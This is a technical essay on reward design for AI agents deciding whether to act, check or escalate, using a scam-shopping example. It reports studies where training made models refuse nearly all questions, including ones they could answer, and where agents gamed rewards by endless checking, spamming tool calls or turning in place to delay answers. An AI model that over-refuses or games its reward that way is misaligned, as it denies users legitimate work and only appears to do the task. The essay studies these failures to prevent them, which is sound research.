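Even with well-chosen rewards and penalties, an agent can make the wrong choice if it misjudges the chance of fraud. In the example, the true chance is 20%, and checking gains 0.48 points per shop. An agent that believes the chance is 1% will buy without checking and lose 1.0 points per shop, which is 1.48 worse than checking. An agent that believes the chance is 60% will leave and miss out on the 0.48, so underestimating the risk loses about three times as many points as overestimating it.

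In pattern recognition, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A web agent that tends to trust investment sites too much might likewise need a stricter threshold for them than for bookshops.

An agent does the most damage when it is confident and wrong, because nothing prompts it to check or ask. Shaikh simulated this by making some tasks that would fail look like successes to the model. As the share of failures disguised this way rose from 0 to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model asked for help less often. Convincing fake stores, like the ordinary-looking ones that fooled the most agents in ScamWorld, could have the same effect on a shopping agent.

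### Do models follow the costs they are given?

If an agent could act on the costs stated in its instructions, developers might not need to train this behaviour. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on decisions with a known human answer: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. Each model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

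In this set-up a correct action costs nothing, a wrong one costs c_w and escalation costs c_ℓ. The human is always right. The model should therefore escalate when its chance of being correct is below

$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. To separate each model's caution from its confidence, the researchers told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. They then looked for the stated accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

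Without any stated costs, these implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. By this estimate, the last two would escalate more often than not even with perfect information. Size and model family didn't predict the thresholds. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above that of the larger GPT-5-mini. A developer who swaps models may therefore get an agent that asks far more or far less, even with the same instructions.

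The models also behaved as though their accuracy were between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, when it was really between 75% and 80%. Such a bias in effect shifts the threshold for acting. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points and aims for a threshold of 75% will act when its accuracy is only 65%.

The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often each made the better choice.

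| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it could also reason at length before deciding. GPT-5-mini, which always reasons a little, improved with either stated costs or longer reasoning, and improved most with both.

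Other tests with stated penalties used questions with known answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty for errors was so high that they should mostly have declined. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal in multiple-choice questions, and compared the models with a rational policy. One setting gave 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one. If a refusal scores 0, the model should answer only when it is at least about 89% sure.

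*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows why a higher refusal rate can mislead. Moon stated a threshold in the prompt and tested twelve versions of small open models on trivia questions. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Within that format, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, equivalent to moving λ from 1 to 9, lowered abstention by less than a percentage point when it should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. A web agent with a prominent "abandon purchase" tool could likewise stop more often because of how the option is presented, regardless of the stakes, and its developer might mistake the extra stops for good judgment.

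These models had little room to reason in their replies, which may partly explain why they did worse than the reasoning models in *Act or Escalate?*. Many of the models in these tests are small or more than a year old, and none of the tests used web pages.

Training worked better than instructions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost of an error and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data, and when an error cost 2 to 50 times as much as an escalation.

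When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and still calculated correctly. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for escalating. A web agent would face this harder version of the task because it wouldn't be told how likely a shop is to be a scam.

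## Why can a penalty for being scammed teach an agent to refuse everything?

If a developer subtracts points whenever the agent pays a scammer and scores nothing else, the agent gets the highest possible score by never buying anything. Adding a point for each purchase from an honest shop fixes that flaw, but refusing everything may still be the best policy the agent can find. In the running example, where one shop in five is a scam, an agent that can't tell the shops apart averages −1.0 points if it buys from all of them, 0 if it refuses them all and 0.48 if it checks first. But an agent that never checks during training never discovers that checking is best, so training moves it towards refusing everything, the better of the two policies it has tried.

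*Honesty over Accuracy* shows that a model able to tell easy tasks from hard ones can learn to decline mostly the hard ones, but may decline everything if the penalty for wrong answers is too large. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A correct solution earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and "I don't know" scored 0. With λ between 1 and 5, the model declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, and its wrong answers fell from about 15% to under 2%. With λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but only 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it learned to decline everything.

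The policy in that last result wasn't the best one available. At λ = 20, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being right is above about 95%. The model trained with λ = 10 got roughly 98% of the easy puzzles right when it answered them, so answering them would presumably have been the better choice at λ = 20 too. The rewards and penalties alone therefore don't explain why the model stopped answering at λ = 20.

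### How refusal spreads to tasks the model can do

These payoffs became popular as a remedy for hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed instructing models in tests to answer only if their confidence is above some level t. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If t is 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, as in the shopping example. They proposed these payoffs for tests, but other researchers have used them as a training reward.

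A rational agent given these payoffs would follow Chow's rule, but Che and colleagues proved that training on them can lead a model to refuse even the questions it would answer correctly.

Their analysis starts with a model that makes a yes-or-no decision to answer. A number inside the model, v, sets the probability of answering:

$$\sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

If the model's answer would be right with probability q, answering is worth m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average. The reward pushes v up or down with a strength of

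$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,m$$

The saturation factor, the part in front of m, is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A model gets feedback on whether answering is rewarded only when it answers, so one that almost always refuses gets almost no further feedback.

Developers usually rely on a second force to stop a model from drifting this far: the penalty for moving away from a reference copy, which here is the base model saved before training. This penalty is called the KL anchor, after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A coefficient β sets its strength. The anchor pulls v back towards its original value, v₀, with a strength of

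$$\beta\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,(v_0-v)$$

This pull contains the same saturation factor. If the base model answers 88% of questions, the pull is about 0.5β when training has lowered that share to 50%. When the share has fallen to 0.1%, the model has drifted much further from the base model, but the pull is only about 0.009β.

The anchor's total penalty is also limited. With the same base model, an agent that never answers loses about 2.1β points per question, which is at most about 0.11 points for the usual β range of 0.001 to 0.05. If the base model loses more than this by answering, refusing everything scores better even with the anchor.

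For easy questions, m is positive and pushes v up, so neither formula by itself explains why a model would stop answering them. With a separate v for every question, the model would end up close to Chow's rule. But a neural network computes v for all questions with the same weights. If most of the training questions are too hard, the updates lower v for every question, including the easy ones. The model then rarely attempts an easy question, so it rarely earns the reward that would raise v again. In the same way, training on many fake stores could make a shopping agent less willing to buy from honest ones.

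In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, the collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the model can choose to refuse during training, and all questions share a decision signal that stays within a limited range. This limit slows the model in learning to treat easy and hard questions differently.

The average reward rises from below zero towards zero during the collapse, as the model makes fewer penalized mistakes, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement. To notice the collapse, the developer of a shopping agent would also have to track how many purchases it completes at honest shops.

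### The collapse in an experiment

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They set λ to 4.5, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only above about 82% confidence. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on four-fifths of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. It had to choose between answering and refusing in the first token of every response, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly.

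The researchers measured that probability on 500 easy questions held out of training. Within ten updates, the median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer the questions, and when they forced it to, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout.

In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the anchor. The median probability stayed at 1.000 at every measurement. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. The reward's gradient, which is how strongly the reward pushes on the model's weights, was 108 in the control and 0 in the collapsed model. The anchor's gradient in the collapsed model was below one billionth.

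A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B collapsed just as quickly, although that model started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65 because the model still refused many easy questions.

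These experiments show the collapse in question answering, not on web pages. The researchers also chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. A shopping agent takes many steps before it refuses, can look for evidence along the way, and explains a refusal in its own words instead of choosing a special token. Che and colleagues didn't test free-text refusals. The mechanism could still affect shopping agents, because the same weights also produce their decisions at different shops.

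### How GRPO loses the size of the penalty

When an agent trained with GRPO refuses too much, lowering the penalty for being scammed may change nothing. Suppose the agent attempts a scam site eight times, buying in six attempts and refusing in two. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each refusal earns 0, which is 0.75 above the average, and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.73. With a penalty of 9, the average is −6.75 and the standard deviation is 3.90, so the advantage is again +1.73.

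At an honest shop, where each purchase earns 1 point, the same split gives refusals an advantage of −1.73. The table also shows the advantages calculated without the division.

| Advantage of a refusal | Scam, penalty of 1 | Scam, penalty of 9 | Honest shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the division | +1.73 | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| Without the division | +0.75 | +6.75 | −0.75 |

Suppose that one site in five is a scam and the agent can't tell scams from real sites. With the division, a refusal has an average advantage of −1.04, so training leads the agent to buy everywhere, whatever the penalty. It would lead the agent to refuse everywhere only if more than half of the sites were scams. Without the division and with a penalty of 9, a refusal's average advantage is +0.75, so training leads the agent to refuse everywhere. It would do so whenever more than 10% of the sites were scams.

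The mix of training sites can therefore matter more than the penalty. ScamWorld's 363 scam sites and 53 legitimate ones would make a poor training set, because an agent that couldn't tell them apart would learn to refuse with or without the division. Adding honest shops would help, but adding a penalty for leaving them would not, since the division cancels the size of that penalty too. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, similarly mix harmless requests into safety training to keep the model from refusing every request.

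The penalty cancels completely in this example because purchases always fail at scam sites and always succeed at honest shops. Other deductions from the reward, such as a small one for checking, would make the cancellation inexact. In question answering, a model can give both right and wrong answers to the same question, so the size of the penalty still has some effect. But Che and colleagues show that this effect also disappears once answers become so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. A lone wrong answer among refusals gets the same advantage whether the penalty is 1 or 9. At λ = 4.5, GRPO then encourages answers that are between 50% and 82% likely to be right, although they lose points on average under the developer's chosen reward.

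### Where the same payoffs worked

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model declined 84.5% of the time, so it was refusing largely where it should.

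Refusing everything was never the better strategy in that setting. A version of the model trained without credit for declining answered almost every question and got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would gain about 21 points per 100 questions. Che and colleagues suggest that this kind of training data explains why the model didn't collapse into refusing everything.

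But when Wei and colleagues ran the experiment without retrieved documents, the version that always answered got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong, a loss of about 14 points per 100 questions. The model trained with the three-level reward still answered 55% of the questions, most of them correctly. So a model doesn't necessarily learn to refuse everything, even when answering every test question loses points.

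In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with penalties that varied with a stated confidence threshold. The share of TriviaQA's trivia questions that the model answered also fell sharply, from 79% to between 28% and 46%, depending on the version of the training. Three of the four versions still scored slightly worse on average than a model that refuses everything.

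The payoffs that worked in *TruthRL* did more harm when *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied them to Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B ended up declining 83% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. In pilot runs, models often declined everything. Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain wrong answers and refusals but no correct answer. A refusal always scores above average in such a group, and early in training these were the most common of the groups that influenced refusals.

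Their remedy counts a refusal as a mistake if any attempt in the group found the correct answer, and rewards it only if none did. In the first phase of training, they score wrong answers and refusals equally on some of the questions, so that groups without a correct answer don't push the model towards refusing. With this training, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers on Natural Questions rose from 38.7% to 42.7%, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%. A developer training a shopping agent on simulated sites already knows which shops are honest, so they would find it easier to identify mistaken refusals.

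Some models have the opposite problem and refuse so rarely that the reward for refusing has nothing to reinforce. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Knowing When to Quit*, trained Qwen3-8B on the number puzzle Countdown with the same three-level reward. The model refused only 0.5% of the puzzles. They then added a step called hindsight refusal, which lets the model learn from refusals it didn't produce itself. The step takes each failed attempt, keeps the reasoning, replaces the wrong answer with a refusal that summarises the attempt, and gives the new version a score of 0.

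With this step, the model refused 37% of the puzzles and solved 61%, slightly more than before training. On Sudoku, which wasn't part of its training, it refused 37% and solved 46%, about as many as before. A comparison model that only imitated a fixed set of correct solutions and refusals refused 95% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none. Blanket refusal can therefore come from imitating examples as well as from penalties.

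A developer could rewrite a shopping agent's failures in the same way, so that the agent stops before paying the scammer. But if the agent hadn't seen any sign of fraud, the rewritten rollout would train it to stop without a reason. It would be better to rewrite rollouts in which the agent mentions a specific risk and then pays anyway, as happened in 45% of the deceptions in ScamWorld.

### Reporting confidence instead of refusing

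Che and colleagues propose removing refusal from training. The model must answer every question and report how confident it is. The surrounding software applies the threshold only after training, for example by withholding answers with less than 90% confidence. The model keeps getting feedback on easy questions because it can't refuse them.

To encourage honest reports, they use the Brier score. If the model reports confidence c, it scores

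$$1-(Y-c)^2$$

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 80% of the time averages 0.84 if it reports 80%, but only 0.80 if it reports 100% and 0.75 if it reports 50%.

The Brier score alone would reward deliberate mistakes. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, but it could score a perfect 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. The researchers therefore add a larger reward for correct answers.

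They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse. The share of questions it would answer at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98% and 94%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

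For a shopping agent, always answering would mean always buying, even from scammers. This is harmless on simulated sites, but the agent doesn't need to buy anything in training, because the developer already knows which sites are scams. The agent could stop at the payment page and report the probability that the shop is honest. The software would then pay only if that probability was above a threshold, which the developer could raise for bank transfers without retraining the agent.

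ScamWorld gives some reason to expect this to work, because models recognised nearly all of its scam sites when asked directly. A required report could bring that knowledge into the decision to pay. But the agent may already have given the site the user's address by then, so the software would also need to ask for a report before earlier risky steps. Even if the agent knows how likely a shop is to be honest, it still doesn't know whether the user would accept a surcharge.

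Confidence estimates that are accurate on familiar tasks may be wrong on new ones. Terven and colleagues trained a separate model on TriviaQA to estimate whether each answer was correct, and released only answers whose estimate was above a threshold. With the threshold at 85%, the released answers were right 89% of the time on new TriviaQA questions but only 66% of the time on a different set of questions, NQ-Open. An agent trained on rebuilt scam sites could similarly be too confident about a new kind of fraud.

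*Honesty over Accuracy* also reports a result that counts against the repair. When mistakes on mathematics problems carried no penalty, a model trained to decline performed as well as one trained to state its confidence, and it performed better when mistakes were penalized.

Scoring confidence does give the agent a reason to check. In the running example, an agent that reports 80% confidence in every shop gets an average score of 0.84. If it checks first, it can report about 97% for the shops that pass and 18% for those that don't, which raises its average to about 0.95. That gain of 0.11 is barely more than the 0.1 points deducted for the check, even though the information is worth 0.58 points to the user. To strengthen the incentive, the developer would have to give the confidence score more weight or find another way to reward the agent for gathering evidence.

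## How can training pay an agent for gathering evidence?

The simplest option is to add no reward for checking and rely on the outcome reward. In the running example, checking first scores better on average than buying immediately. But GRPO compares attempts at one shop at a time, and four shops in five are honest. At an honest shop, an agent that buys without checking scores 1, while one that checks first scores 0.9 because the check deducts 0.1, so GRPO favours buying without checking.

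Suppose that in each group of four rollouts, two buy immediately and two check first, and that the check is always right. When the purchase is a scam, the rollouts that buy immediately score −9 and those that check first score −0.1.

| Advantage of checking | Honest shop | Scam | Average over all shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| With division by the standard deviation | −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Without the division | −0.05 | +4.45 | +0.85 |

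The division gives a difference of 0.1 points the same weight as a difference of 8.9. Standard GRPO would therefore teach this agent not to check, even though checking is the better policy under the developer's payoffs. Without the division, the outcome reward favors checking, but the agent learns this only from the one shop in five that is a scam.

### A bonus for every check

A developer could instead reward checks directly. If each check subtracts 0.1 points and adds a bonus of 0.15, the agent gains 0.05 points every time, whether or not it learns anything. Opening the terms page 50 times and then leaving earns 2.5 points, while buying from an honest shop earns 1. The agent's best policy is therefore to keep checking until it reaches the step limit.

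Randløv and Alstrøm described an early example of this kind of mistake in 1998. Their agent was learning to ride a bicycle and earned rewards for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports on a language model trained to call chemistry tools. One version of the reward gave the model credit for making the calls a question required but, like a flat bonus, included no penalty for extra ones. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the model made 18.33, half of them repeats, and in 97% of attempts it used up its budget without answering. When the researchers added a penalty for unnecessary calls, the model made about three calls per question and always finished.

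A bonus smaller than the penalty for a check does less damage. A bonus of 0.08 reduces the net penalty from 0.1 to 0.02, so the agent checks when the chance of a scam is between about 0.9% and 50%, instead of between 1.8% and 46%. Giving the 0.15 bonus only once per shop also stops the endless checking, but the agent still gains 0.05 from the first check, so it would check even a shop it had almost no reason to doubt. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, noting that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which behaviour scores best.

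Rewards for search agents, which answer questions by looking things up, are more elaborate. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds 0.5% of the answer's score for each tool call, up to 30 calls, so an answer that scores zero gets no bonus. In a shop, that rule could still reward pointless page visits before a lucky purchase. *SAAS* (2026) instead penalises searches beyond the fewest that any correct attempt needed. But at an honest shop, a blind purchase is a correct attempt with no checks, so the agent would lose points for every check it made there, even though it couldn't have known that the shop was honest. In *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025), a language model labels each tool call, and the reward credits one cross-check per claim and penalises redundant calls even when the answer is right. This works only if the model can distinguish a genuine check from an empty one.

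### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policy is best. The developer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the situation is. A step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

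where γ is the discount on later rewards, set to 1 here for simplicity. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt at the task.

Suppose the potential is 0.15 times the number of checks made so far. Each check still earns 0.15, but when the agent buys or leaves, the potential drops to zero and the agent loses all the reward it earned this way. Ten checks earn 1.5 points and then lose 1.5, which leaves the agent with only the penalty for making them.

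A better potential would be the agent's expected score from buying or leaving right away, whichever is higher. When the chance of a scam is 20%, the agent should leave, so the potential is 0. If the shop passes the check, the chance falls to 2.6% and the potential rises to 0.74. If the check flags the shop, the potential stays at 0. Since 78 in 100 shops pass, a check earns 0.58 on average, which equals the value of information calculated earlier. Opening a page that leaves the probability unchanged earns nothing.

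*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate, provided that it is zero wherever an attempt can end. A bad potential can still slow learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy.

Shaping makes no difference if GRPO adds each rollout's rewards into one total. It shifts every total and the group's average by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. Shaping can help only if training credits each step separately.

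### Paying for information about the right answer

Several methods for search agents measure a step's value by how much closer it brings the model to the correct answer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), calculate after every turn how probable the model finds the correct answer a, given the question q and everything in the attempt so far. The turn earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability:

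$$r_t = \log \pi(a \mid q, o_{\le t}) - \log \pi(a \mid q, o_{\le t-1})$$

Here π is the model's policy, o≤t is the attempt up to turn t, and the logarithm is averaged over the answer's tokens. The final turn receives an ordinary outcome reward for the answer. IGPO normalises the two kinds of reward separately within each group of rollouts, then credits each turn with its own reward plus those of all later turns.

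Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions using Google search. With both the information reward and the outcome reward, it averaged 60.2 across seven sets of questions on a score for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 51.9 for GRPO with the outcome reward alone and 53.5 for the information reward alone. The gain over GRPO was larger for the 3B model, which rose from 32.3 to 48.9. Small models often fail in every rollout of a group. The outcome reward then gives no way to tell the rollouts apart, but the information reward is still higher for useful searches than for useless ones.

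*IG-Search* (2026), which also rewards information gain at each step, showed smaller improvements, beating the best alternatives by 1.6 and 0.9 percentage points. *CIGPO* (2026) measures the gain with a frozen copy of the model, so the reward for the same evidence doesn't drift as the policy changes. *InfoPO* (2026) applies a related idea to users' replies.

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) turns information gain into potential-based shaping. The potential is the log-probability that a saved copy of the model assigns to the correct answer, and it is set to zero at the end. With Qwen-2.5-7B, this method got an average of 41.7% of answers exactly correct, compared with 37.3% for PPO with only an outcome reward. A version of PPO that also rewarded each correctly executed tool call got only 29.5%, which is some direct evidence that rewarding activity can be worse than adding no extra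 reward.

Rewarding information gain discourages endless checking better than a flat bonus does, because repeating a check that reveals nothing new gets a reward of about zero before normalisation. But normalisation subtracts the group's average gain from every turn, so a turn that reveals nothing new loses points when that average is positive and gains them when it is negative.

A bigger problem for a shopping agent is that information gain doesn't depend on the stakes. In the running example, the check raises the log-probability of the truth by about 0.30 on average when the chance of a scam is 20%, and by 0.41 when the chance is 60%. But at 60% the agent should leave regardless of what the check shows, so the information is worth nothing to the user. Unless the reward subtracts the gain at the end, as *TIPS* does, it is larger for the useless check than for the useful one.

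Information gain can also reward lucky guesses. Each turn includes the model's reasoning, so an agent that writes "this store is surely fake" on a hunch may make the answer "fake" more probable, which earns it a reward if the hunch is right.

### Paying for what the evidence supports

In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (November 2026), Sin, Feng and colleagues base the reward on the evidence the agent has seen, regardless of the hidden truth. They call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB).

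One task hides a red cylinder under one of four cups. The agent lifts cup 1 and finds a green cylinder, then lifts cup 3 and finds nothing. The red cylinder is now equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. If the agent guesses cup 4, an outcome reward gives it 1 or 0 depending on luck. RLVB gives it −7.42 for guessing, whether or not the guess is right, and 0 for lifting cup 2 or cup 4.

To calculate this, the simulator uses the exact posterior, which is the probability of every possible hidden state θ given all the observations so far. It starts from the probabilities p₀ before any evidence and multiplies in how likely each state makes each observation o:

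$$b(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)\prod_s p(o_s \mid \theta)$$

In these tasks, each hidden state either allows an observation or rules it out, so the simulator only needs to list the states and cross off those that contradict the evidence.

A teacher, which is a program and not a second language model, then compares the value of answering with the value of looking further:

$$Q(\text{answer}) = \log(c\,\hat\rho) \qquad\quad Q(\text{look}) = \sum_o p(o)\,V(b_o)$$

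The factor c shrinks with every step, so delay slightly lowers the value of answering. The estimate ρ̂ is the agent's chance of answering correctly on the current evidence, measured from its own earlier answers. The teacher values a look by averaging V(b_o), the value of the best action after observation o, over the observations the look might produce. The reward therefore uses Howard's value of information. With two cups left, an answer is right at most half the time, but lifting one more cup reveals the answer and takes only one step, so the teacher puts almost all of its probability on lifting. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to the agent's action.

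Because ρ̂ comes from the agent's own record, the teacher asks for more evidence where the agent tends to misread it.

In training, the agent proposes several next turns from the same point in a game. RLVB makes a turn more likely if it scores above the average of the others, without dividing the difference by the standard deviation. Each turn is therefore compared only with alternatives based on the same evidence, and the simulator doesn't have to play the game to the end for each one. Before every action, the agent writes a belief line, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". This line doesn't affect the reward, but the update changes the probability of the whole turn, including the line.

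Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on seven kinds of puzzle, such as the cups and Minesweeper, and tested them on three benchmarks. HiddenGames contains new games of the same kinds. In Pro-Worlds, the agent views a large picture through a small window and has to work out what the picture shows. RoboQuest is a set of robot tasks in simulated kitchens. The models were not trained on Pro-Worlds or RoboQuest, and RoboQuest has no exact posterior.

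Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 percentage points on average, from 25.6% to 42.7%. Asking an untrained model to write the belief line raised accuracy by 3.8 points. Training with an outcome reward lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO. PPO raised accuracy by 7.9 points when a language model that knew the hidden answer also graded the agent's stated beliefs, but such a judge can penalise justified uncertainty and reward a lucky guess.

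The researchers then checked whether the agents had enough evidence when they answered. They counted the evidence as sufficient when the exact posterior gave one answer a probability of at least 95% or, in RoboQuest, when the agent had met every requirement of the task.

| Attempts answered on sufficient evidence | Before training | After RLVB |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8% | 51% |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4% | 12% |
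| RoboQuest | 36% | 74% |

The trained agents were more accurate because they gave more well-supported answers. With the same amount of evidence, they were no more accurate than the untrained agents, and on HiddenGames they were somewhat less accurate.

### Acting on a belief, and choosing what to look at

The trained agents mainly learned to act on what they had written. When the evidence was insufficient and the belief line still named several answers, untrained agents answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. Trained agents did so on 0.1% to 2.2%. Agents in ScamWorld failed in a similar way to the untrained agents, often mentioning a specific risk and paying anyway. This similarity is the best reason to think RLVB could help a shopping agent.

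Adding a reward for the belief line itself made the lines more accurate on HiddenGames for two of the three models, but it did not improve the agents' answers on any benchmark. An agent trained with only that reward did no better on HiddenGames than an untrained one, and much worse on RoboQuest. These results support the part of Che and colleagues' proposal that leaves the final decision to software, since an agent trained to report its confidence may not act on it.

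Training also did little to teach the agents where to look. They chose one of the most informative actions in 40% of HiddenGames situations, up from 37% before training, and in 53% of Pro-Worlds situations, up from 52%. The agents gained by taking more steps, with a typical step adding about as much evidence as before.

The reward gave the models little reason to choose better steps. A model loses several points by answering too early, but in most tasks it loses only about 0.2 more by wasting a step than by taking the best one. One model learned to delay its answer by turning on the spot in a maze. Under stricter rules that rejected such empty steps, the share of steps that added evidence rose from 21% to 28% on HiddenGames but barely changed on the other two benchmarks.

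Training the agents to be more patient also caused new failures. They ended 19% of HiddenGames attempts without an answer, up from 7% before training. This happened mostly in Minesweeper, where they kept going after their steps had stopped revealing anything. They also gave wrong answers despite having sufficient evidence in 10–15% of attempts, up from 2–4%, because they more often reached the decisive evidence and then misread it.

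### What would carry over to a simulated shop?

The developer of a simulated shop knows whether the store is fake, so an outcome reward or information gain can be computed with "fake" or "honest" as the correct answer. An exact posterior also requires knowing how likely each page would be at a fake store and at an honest one. That is feasible in the cups task, which has only four possible worlds, but not in the shop, because nobody can list everything that a terms page might contain.

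A developer could get around this by generating the shops from known probabilities. The program would make one shop in five a scam, then decide, for example, that the terms page names a private payee at 90% of scams and 5% of honest shops. These are the figures of the running example, so the posterior is 20% before the agent reads the terms, 82% if it finds a private payee and 2.6% if it doesn't. The reward for an action could then be its expected value minus that of the best action available. If this is the only useful check, the rewards are:

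| Evidence so far | Buy | Leave | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms not read (20% chance of a scam) | −1.48 | −0.48 | 0 |
| No private payee (2.6%) | 0 | −0.74 | −0.10 |
| Private payee (82%) | −7.18 | 0 | −0.10 |

This method is similar to RLVB but simpler, with points in place of the teacher's log-probabilities. The agent loses 1.48 points for buying blindly, even if the shop turns out to be honest, but loses nothing for a careful purchase, even if the shop turns out to be a scam. It also loses points for refusing on arrival, which discourages blanket refusal. Rereading the terms loses it 0.10 points, which discourages endless checking, but the penalty is small enough that the agent might still waste steps, as the puzzle agents did.

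The posterior would be right only for the clues the program controls. If a language model writes the pages, the fake shops may share a writing style the program doesn't know about. An agent that correctly recognised the style and left would lose points for leaving too early. The agent would also learn the invented probabilities, but real fraudsters may use private payees more or less often than the program assumes. The clues would also have to be related in realistic ways, because one fraudster writes them all.

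A developer could also use a checklist to define sufficient evidence, as RoboQuest does. ScamWorld already marks a key red flag on every scam site, so the developer could count the evidence as sufficient once that flag has appeared on screen. Honest shops have no equivalent, so the developer would have to list the places that a reasonable buyer would inspect, and accept a purchase once the agent had inspected them. RoboQuest used its checklist only for testing, so its results don't show whether a checklist would work as a training reward.

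If neither a generator nor a checklist is realistic enough, a frozen language model could estimate the chance of a scam from the pages the agent has seen. That estimate would be safer in the shaping potential described earlier than in an RLVB-style teacher. RLVB trains the agent to follow the teacher, so an error in the estimate becomes an error in the agent's goal. With potential-based shaping, the outcome reward still sets the goal, and a poor estimate mostly makes learning slower or noisier. But the result of the final purchase still depends on luck, so training needs many shops to average it out.

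RLVB's training procedure would be easier to apply to web agents than its posterior. ScamWorld's agents rarely opened a terms page, which leaves few checks to reward. Sin and colleagues dealt with this kind of problem by letting the teacher choose the action about half the time at first, and less often later. They also started some games with random steps, so that the agent had to act in situations it would rarely have reached by itself. In a simulated shop, the teacher could open the terms page and let the agent decide what to do next.

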